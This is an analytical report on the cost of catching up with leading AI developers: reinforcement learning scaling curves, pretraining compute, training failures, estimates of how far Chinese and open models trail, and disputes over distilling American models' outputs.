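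The number of training runs has also grown. R1's recipe had two reinforcement learning stages. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by having that model learn from the specialists' predictions on its own attempts.

Engineering improvements offset some of these costs. DeepSeek reports that at a length of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, even though more of its parameters are active. Such savings make longer practice affordable, and so far developers seem to have used them to do more of it.

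### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, also measured how ability grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is nearly three times the hours DeepSeek reported for R1's reasoning training, and on newer hardware.

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of these and, every 100 steps, had the model attempt each one 16 times. They found that the average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

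R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 2. At C_mid it reaches 45%. Doubling the compute raises it to 54%, a second doubling to 58.2% and a third to 59.5%. The gains shrink from 9 points to 4.2 and then 1.3, although each doubling adds twice as much compute as the one before.

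The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and predicting the rest. In their largest experiment, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict results up to 100,000, and the later measurements closely matched. The prediction also held for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. A developer can therefore judge a recipe from part of a run, but relying on a very short run is riskier because some methods that looked better with little compute levelled off at lower performance.

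The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. Its fitted ceiling was 61%, higher than those of the other published recipes in the comparison, including versions of DeepSeek's GRPO and DAPO. The table lists the main choices the researchers tested.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Far less compute for the same result |
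| Replacing DAPO's update rule with CISPO or GSPO | Much higher | CISPO also faster in the full recipe |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 52% to 61% | Little difference in the full recipe |
| Longer attempts, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
| Dropping problems the model nearly always solves | Higher | Less compute wasted on easy problems |
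| Writing attempts continuously while training | Similar | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantage | Similar | Similar |
| More attempts at each of fewer problems | Similar | Similar |

The precision setting is a small detail that can matter a lot. Developers use one program to write attempts quickly and another to train on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words. The training algorithm divides one probability by the other, so small errors distort what the model learns. The Chinese developer MiniMax had identified the problem and published the remedy, along with CISPO, a rule that limits how much weight a word can carry in an update. DAPO's clipping can instead discard the word's contribution altogether.

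Each choice mattered less once the whole recipe was in place. The researchers reversed the choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and most versions approached nearly the same ceiling, but more slowly. Returning to DAPO's rule, for example, lowered the fitted steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other, so smaller differences between recipes may be due to chance.

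A ceiling ought to help followers. In the invented example, a leader that has used eight times C_mid in compute scores 59.5%, and a rival that uses a quarter as much scores 54%. But each curve describes one model trained on one set of problems. The leader can raise its ceiling with a larger model, longer attempts or new problems, and then add more compute. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a strong base model also reduces the compute needed for reasoning training. A rival with a weaker base would need more compute to reach the same result, and couldn't reach it at all if its ceiling were too low.

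Many developers may also stop before getting near a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that gains normally flatten only beyond the budgets of most reinforcement learning runs. A simpler rule, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits the earlier part of the curve about as well. Its predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics and less so in programming and planning. If each doubling adds 3 points, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget ends up about 10 points behind, whatever the size of the leader's budget.

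None of this research covers agents that work for hours on unfamiliar tasks. Khatri and colleagues tested mainly mathematics and some programming, using problems similar to those in training. They do not establish how their curve changes with the amount of pretraining, which a rival planning its budget would most want to know.

### Whether a follower can buy the practice material later

More training also requires more tasks, and harder ones as the models improve. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from suppliers such as Scale AI, which has a product head for agents and RL environments.

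ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that leading laboratories pay a premium for the best new environments, and that suppliers often sell them more widely and "far more cheaply" some months later. The article gives the example of a follower that pays a tenth of the original price, but that figure is hypothetical.

The delay may set a follower back less than it seems, because an environment that has become too easy for the leader's model can still be about the right difficulty for a weaker one, which solves its tasks sometimes but not always. However, the follower can't buy environments that the leader built in-house, and a supplier may agree not to resell its best work.

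Followers can also make their own training environments and tasks. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks automatically. For V4, it had the model grade attempts at work that a simple program can't mark, using written criteria, and trained the model to grade better at the same time. DeepSeek says this took little human labelling. The method saves labour but adds to the computing bill, since the model has to write the assessments as well as the attempts.

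Cheaper environments lower only part of the cost of reasoning training. If a follower pays $1 million for environments that cost the leader $10 million, it saves $9 million, but it must still pay to train its model on the tasks. As the model's attempts at the tasks grow longer, that training takes up more of the budget.

### The price of copying at 5% and at 100%

The table uses DeepSeek's figures for V3 to show how much the growth of reasoning training matters to a rival. It compares a reasoning stage that costs 5% as much as the $5.6 million base model, roughly R1's share, with one that costs as much as the base model. The times assume the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

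| | Reasoning stage at 5% | Reasoning stage at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the reasoning stage | $0.28 million | $5.6 million |
| Time on 2,048 chips | 3 days | 57 days |
| Cost including the base model | $5.9 million | $11.2 million |
| Share of the total already paid by a rival with an equal base model | 95% | 50% |

If reasoning training rises from 5% of the pretraining cost to 100%, the total cost less than doubles for a rival that starts from nothing. But a rival that already has an equally good base model, as DeepSeek did once it had V3, only has to pay for reasoning training, so its cost rises twentyfold. With a pretraining budget of $500 million, that would be an increase from $25 million to $500 million. Many companies could find $25 million after seeing a competitor succeed, but far fewer could find $500 million.

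Time matters as much as money. R1's final runs took less than 12 days on 512 chips. A reasoning stage as large as V3's whole training would occupy those 512 chips for about 227 days, much longer than the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. A rival would need more chips or fall further behind, even if it made no mistakes.

A follower would make fewer mistakes than the first developer, because the method is still easy to copy and published papers let it skip many of the failed experiments behind them. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train V4's specialists, with settings close to those it had already published. Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL from other teams' published techniques and released the code for fitting their curves. The leading American companies may have better unpublished methods, particularly for long agent tasks, but published methods were good enough to bring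 V4's reasoning to within three to six months of the best closed models, by DeepSeek's own estimate.

A leader's model may already have made millions of long attempts during training, and what it learned from them is in its weights. Even a rival that knows the whole recipe has to generate and mark its own attempts on its own chips, though it may be able to shorten the work by training on the leader's answers.

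## How long rivals take to match a large pretraining run

DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days partly because it was finishing its own strong base model at the time. A rival without such a model has to pretrain one first. Other developers took between seven months and two years to do that after GPT-3 and GPT-4.

People often confuse matching a run's compute with matching the ability it produced. Matching the compute means performing as many arithmetic operations, which takes a comparable amount of chip time. A rival matches the ability when its own model does equally well on tests, and better methods may make that possible with far less compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did better than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of its compute. Meta used more than twice GPT-4's compute on a model called Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released.

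Analysts can estimate a run's compute if they know the size of the model and the amount of text. Each parameter that works on a token takes part in about six operations, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustment:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (10²⁴ is a trillion trillion.)

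When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overestimates the compute used to train efficient models, so it is least reliable for the developers who get the most out of their chips.

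### GPT-3 and its followers

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how other developers caught up. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

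Cottier's estimates show how much easier the job became in those two years:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta had newer chips, up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and could use published methods and free software that did not exist in 2020.

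DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data for such a model. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that it would be so useful, which GPT-3 gave them. He guesses that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have needed another six months to discover this, with a range of one to 18 months. For other rivals, the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Data was a minor expense, at roughly $660,000 for the raw text.

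A larger compute budget could partly make up for less skill. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a total compute budget of $2 million. With $10 million, a developer could make more mistakes and still succeed, and about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience would have been enough.

Even then, publication dates did not show when models were ready. By Cottier's estimate, OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for nine months. DeepMind took about 11 months to match GPT-3, counting from when GPT-3 was ready, but outsiders did not learn this until the end of 2021.

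Runs of this size later became common. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts five models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that probably exceeded that amount.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, except for V3's, which follows from the formula.

| Model | Public date | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's compute |
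|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 9 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 12 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 | 38 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21 | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 23 | 460 | 22 |

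Google passed GPT-4's compute within nine months, and Meta did so within 16. Anthropic matched GPT-4's ability after a year, apparently with slightly less compute, though Epoch AI inferred Anthropic's compute from test scores. DeepSeek took 21 months to match GPT-4's ability and never came near its compute.

The leading models' training compute grew slowly while these rivals were catching up. Two years after GPT-4, some of the best models on sale had used less than twice its compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 38 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used 34 × 10²⁴. OpenAI used more compute for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 64 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but many people found the model disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If OpenAI had multiplied its compute every year and gained as much from it as before, rivals that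 matched GPT-4 would still have been much further behind OpenAI.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. They came from 12 developers, including three in China (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI) and the Saudi oil company Aramco. DeepSeek was not among them, though its models had caused more alarm in Washington than any others.

Grok 3 shows how quickly a rich newcomer can reach a large training run. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, and less than two years later the company had trained Grok 3 in the largest run with a reasonably firm public compute estimate. Its next model, Grok 4, is estimated at close to 500 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a much larger share going to reinforcement learning. But xAI did not gain a correspondingly large lead in capability. In his essay on followers with less computing power, Ho of Epoch AI suggests that both models were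 probably inefficient for their size.

### What the models of 2026 used

In 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about as much compute as DeepSeek had used for V3. Both companies moved to larger runs in 2026. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* give the figures needed for the formula. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from South Korea's SK Telecom, gives a planned budget based on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips running for about 75 days.

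| Model | Public date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 |
| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 33 billion | | 2.5 (planned) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 33 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 to 21 |

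The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra work of processing very long texts, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

A year after V3, a telephone company could plan a run of nearly the same size. DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 still used less than half of GPT-4's compute. The range for K3 is only an illustration, which assumes that Moonshot used at least as many tokens as it did for K2 and no more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. At the top of that range, Moonshot would have matched GPT-4's compute 40 months after GPT-4 came out.

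Money probably didn't hold Moonshot back. K3's pretraining would have cost roughly $16 million to $33 million at V3's cost per operation, and Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the company raised $2 billion in May alone. Chips are harder than money for a Chinese company to get, partly because of American export controls. DeepSeek named its training chips in its V3 report but not in its V4 report. American officials say DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

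Moonshot argues that followers have neglected pretraining. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarises the argument that developers of open models advanced quickly in reinforcement learning and long agent tasks while their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expects that if these developers keep applying better post-training to base models of the same size, they will converge with one another and fall further behind the best closed models. The argument helps Moonshot promote the largest open model to date, but the company also used its own scarce chips to pretrain at that larger scale.

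Nobody outside the leading American companies can say how far K3 remains behind their 2026 models in training compute, because the companies don't publish those figures. Outsiders have only hints about the models' size. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* repeats a rumour that Claude Mythos Preview has 10 trillion parameters, more than three times K3's 2.8 trillion. Even if the rumour is right, estimating training compute would also require the number of active parameters and the amount of training text.

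### Why an old level of ability gets cheaper

V4-Pro is far more capable than GPT-4 was, although DeepSeek trained it with less than half the compute. Developers keep finding network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting text that give the same ability with less compute. Aschenbrenner put this efficiency gain at about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a slightly slower rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), with the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halving about every eight months.

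At threefold a year, GPT-4's run shrinks quickly:

- V3 appeared 21 months, or 1.75 years, after GPT-4.
- Over that time the required compute falls by a factor of 3^1.75, or about 6.8.
- 21 × 10²⁴ divided by 6.8 is about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V3 actually took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, since V3 was better than GPT-4. The rate is also uncertain: Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves every five to 14 months, which would put the compute needed to match GPT-4 after 21 months anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also measured how well models predict text, which is not quite the same as how well models do on tests.

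Companies can differ by more than a year or two of this trend. Llama 3.1 405B came out only five months before V3 and used nearly 12 times as much compute, yet DeepSeek reported that V3's base model did better on most tests. Meta had chosen a conventional design that uses every parameter for every token. Epoch AI also compared V3 with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which used about twice V3's compute and did much worse. It attributed the difference to V3's newer architecture, and perhaps to better data.

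More efficient methods don't close the gap to a leader that also uses them. Suppose OpenAI had repeated GPT-4's 21 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run a year later with methods three times as efficient. The resulting model would previously have required 63 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same methods could have trained a model that previously required 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI would still have used more than six times as much compute.

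The leader also tends to spend more on each new run. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the cost of the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year and has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier. A company in Moonshot's position needs gains of about that size every year just to offset the growth in the leaders' budgets, and larger gains to offset the leaders' better methods too.

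Some abilities also get cheaper more slowly than others. DeepSeek tested the base models of V3.2 and V4 under the same conditions, before any post-training:

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | At least 3.3 | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge (%) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH, competition problems (%) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
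| SimpleQA Verified, obscure facts (%) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric, recall of facts (%) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |

V4-Flash did slightly better than V3.2 on most tests with less compute, thanks to better methods and data, but its recall of obscure facts hardly improved. V4-Pro, built with almost the same methods, nearly doubled both factual-recall scores. It had four times Flash's compute and more than five times as many parameters to store facts in. R1 had also trailed o1 most on obscure facts. A rival that relies on efficiency may therefore match a leader in mathematics well before it matches the leader's breadth of knowledge.

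### What makes a large run hard

A developer also has to put enough chips in one place. V3's main run took about 55 days on 2,048 chips. At the same speed, that cluster would need almost a year to match GPT-4's training compute, and 21 years to match Grok 3's. To match Grok 3's in three months, DeepSeek would need about 175,000 of these chips, and the chip time would cost roughly $740 million. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw more than 120 megawatts, as much as a small city. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally install them on a single site, which needs a suitable building, cooling and power connection.

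Using chips efficiently is difficult even on a small cluster. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek achieved only about 23% of its chips' theoretical speed when it trained V3. V3's design saves arithmetic but requires heavy network traffic, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to go to eight of them in almost every layer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that sending the tokens out once over the slower network links would have taken 11 days. The tokens also have to come back, and both steps are repeated when the model calculates its adjustments, so the traffic alone could have taken longer than the entire run. DeepSeek's engineers avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by arranging for experts on nearby chips to work on the same tokens.

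Hardware failures also interrupt large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and Meta traced more than three-quarters of those stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time training, because software regularly saved the model's state and restarted the run. Staff had to make a major intervention only three times. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 175,000 chips would stop about every 17 minutes. A rival that has never trained at this scale first has to build and test software that can recover from these stops.

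The model itself can become unstable during training. In a loss spike, its prediction errors suddenly jump, and weeks of progress may be at risk. DeepSeek had repeated spikes while training V4, and going back to a saved copy stopped them only temporarily. Its engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the process of assigning tokens to experts seemed to make worse. They remedied this by capping the extreme values and, whenever a spike began, assigning tokens using a slightly older copy of the weights. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why these remedies work. Moonshot had trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike, using its own modified training algorithm.

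Both companies published their remedies, so the next developer can start with them. But a remedy that works at one size may fail at another. SK Telecom's team tried a more efficient form of attention for A.X K1 that looked promising, then found that it behaved unreliably in large trial runs. Testing choices like this takes a lot of computing power. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert recalls that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand top chips to use.

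Preparing training data takes more work than it did for GPT-3. DeepSeek more than doubled its training text between V3 and V4, to over 32 trillion tokens. It had to filter out machine-generated web pages, which can degrade a model, and it gathered more scientific papers and other long documents. A rival without access to a leader's filtered text has to work out by experiment what to keep.

### A failure at Meta and a remark from OpenAI

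Meta had money, chips and recent experience when it trained Llama 4 Behemoth. It announced the model in April 2025, while still training it. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 52 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 16 times as much as V3's. Meta then postponed the release, and its managers reportedly discussed abandoning the model in favour of a closed one. SemiAnalysis attributed the model's problems to several technical decisions, including a shortcut in the attention mechanism that hurt long chains of reasoning and a change, partway through the run, in how the model assigned tokens to experts. Meta has not given a full account, so this diagnosis is second-hand. A year later, Meta replaced the Llama 4 family with a new model, Muse Spark.

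Meta's Behemoth is strong evidence that a rival can buy the compute and still fail to get the capability it wanted. It does not show that a second attempt would take years, because Meta was trying to surpass the best existing models with an untested design when it could have repeated a recipe it already knew.

However, in OpenAI's video *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* (April 2025), Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything OpenAI had by then. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people.

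Paino's small team would have had OpenAI's chips, code and records of what went wrong the first time. A rival has only what others publish, what its own staff have learned and whatever it can steal. His estimate is therefore a better guide to how quickly an old run gets easier for its owner to repeat than to how long a rival would take to match it. It also suggests how much stolen training code could help a company that already has the chips.

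Published work supplies a growing part of what such a rival lacks. Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's method of compressing attention and builds on DeepSeek's way of balancing work between experts. Moonshot has in turn released improvements that DeepSeek can use. According to Lambert, DeepSeek succeeded with R1 by switching to a new method very quickly, whereas Moonshot succeeded with K3 by scaling up known ones. He thinks catching up this way is cheaper than inventing the next method.

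Even with published methods, rivals still need enough chips for a large pretraining run. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu AI had postponed new models because it could no longer rent enough chips.

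## How far rivals trail, and how much they owe to copied outputs

Despite a shortage of chips, Chinese developers stayed roughly half a year behind the American leaders for most of 2026. Several of them had help from training on the American models' answers, so this lag is probably shorter than the time a rival working alone would need to rebuild the same capabilities.

### Estimates from four months to nine

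Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many tests, and has published separate average lags for Chinese models and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Other estimates use narrower sets of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the results in July 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in five fields, including cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

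Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured a model's ability by how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Mozilla's figure comes from the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, combined index | From 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
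| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, same index | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and leading American models | 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | To 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |

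Some of the spread comes from the statistical rule for deciding when two models are level. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test scores. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which favors the open model. Comparing central estimates instead would give an average lag of six months. The rule matters because the scores are imprecise. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the index, with a plausible range of about six points, and the average gap between open and closed models is only eight points.

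The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best closed models, but CAISI found that V4-Pro did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. CAISI has its own loyalties, but it had less opportunity than DeepSeek to pick tests on which the model did well.

Release dates also affect the figures. A backward-looking lag shrinks on the day a follower releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next release. An estimate made just after the follower's release therefore shows a smaller lag than an average over the whole year.

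Scores from blind comparisons are harder to convert into months. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's best model by 39 points on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. On the usual rating scale, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, at about the same rate, although OpenAI's small models do considerably worse on some tests. Two models with close Arena scores can therefore differ greatly in ability.

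Mozilla expected the gap to close. It calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

By November, however, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because the American government had restricted chip rentals to Chinese companies, and American developers had made distillation harder. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Mozilla had counted a gap of only three points in September, but the two gaps can't be compared directly because the index changed its tests in between, and Chinese models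 did slightly worse on the new ones. The nine-month figure is a projection, and Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months when it compared two recent models, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

The evidence for 2026 supports a lag of about four to eight months, measured by public release dates. The UK institute's figures, which compare like with like, show followers gaining on the leaders between 2025 and the middle of 2026. Nobody yet has a comparable figure for the end of the year.

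### What a student model learns from a teacher's answers

DeepSeek ran the best-documented distillation experiment, using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It fine-tuned several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the 800,000 examples from R1's training, about 4 billion tokens, and used no reinforcement learning on the students.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
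|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 steps, that version solved 47% of the AIME problems, while the student trained on R1's answers solved 72.6%, probably because a worked solution shows the student an approach it might never have found on its own.

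A follower can start cheaply by training a model on a leader's answers, then improve it with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepScaleR's cheap reinforcement learning run started from the smallest student model and raised its AIME score from about 29% to 43%.

The students copied some abilities better than others. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 95% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only about 70% of its scores on AIME and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA. Training on four billion tokens, mostly about mathematics and programming, can teach a model how to work through a problem but can't fill large gaps in its scientific knowledge.

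Ho looked for evidence across a wider range of tasks and found little. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so he treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large ones they learned from. He bases his guess of a several-fold saving on this evidence. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of tasks.

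DeepSeek's experiment also differs from a Chinese company's attempt to copy Claude or GPT. DeepSeek owned the teacher, could read its complete chains of thought and could select the best examples. Its students were much smaller or weaker than R1, so they had a lot to learn. A company only six months behind starts closer to its teacher and normally sees only the final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that copied answers help, but a poor basis for estimating how much they help at the frontier.

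### The dispute over R1's training data

In January 2025, within days of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that Microsoft had noticed suspicious data collection from OpenAI's service in 2024, and that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". OpenAI later said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation.

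The American government repeated the accusation with more authority in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1. It describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development work, and says the Chinese government probably knew of it.

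The agencies' list of distilled models fits the original R1 poorly. It names 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, came out early enough to be used for the original R1. The list does not include o1, the model that R1 matched.

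In response to questions from Nature's reviewers in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3-Base, like other models trained on web pages, had probably been trained on some AI-written text. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories also reject the broader claim that distillation explains their progress. A commentary from Fudan University criticised the American companies for coordinating against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded for safety research.

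Copying explains R1's reinforcement learning less well than it explains other parts of the model. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected the full chains of thought from the product. R1-Zero's large gains came from automatic checks of its own answers, which required no teacher model.

Copied text could have helped DeepSeek before that point. If V3-Base was trained on many worked solutions by GPT-4o, it might already have had the kind of reasoning habits that Llama learned from Claude's solutions in the Countdown experiment. Replications of DeepSeek's method don't settle this, because the Qwen base models they used may also have been trained on copied text. DeepSeek could also have used outputs from American models in later fine-tuning, especially for writing and general questions.

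The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek may have paid little for that data. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. The larger omission is the money American developers spent on the models that generated the answers, which DeepSeek never had to pay.

R1 remains strong evidence that a capable team can rebuild a leader's reasoning training without stealing its weights. It is much weaker evidence of how long that would take if the leader had released nothing, because DeepSeek could read the o1 announcement, query earlier models and train on web data containing a lot of text those models had written.

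### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

The evidence of copying is much stronger for the models that followed R1. Anthropic disclosed in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation, according to Toner's April testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Toner, 2026). ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, which leaves only about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot combined.

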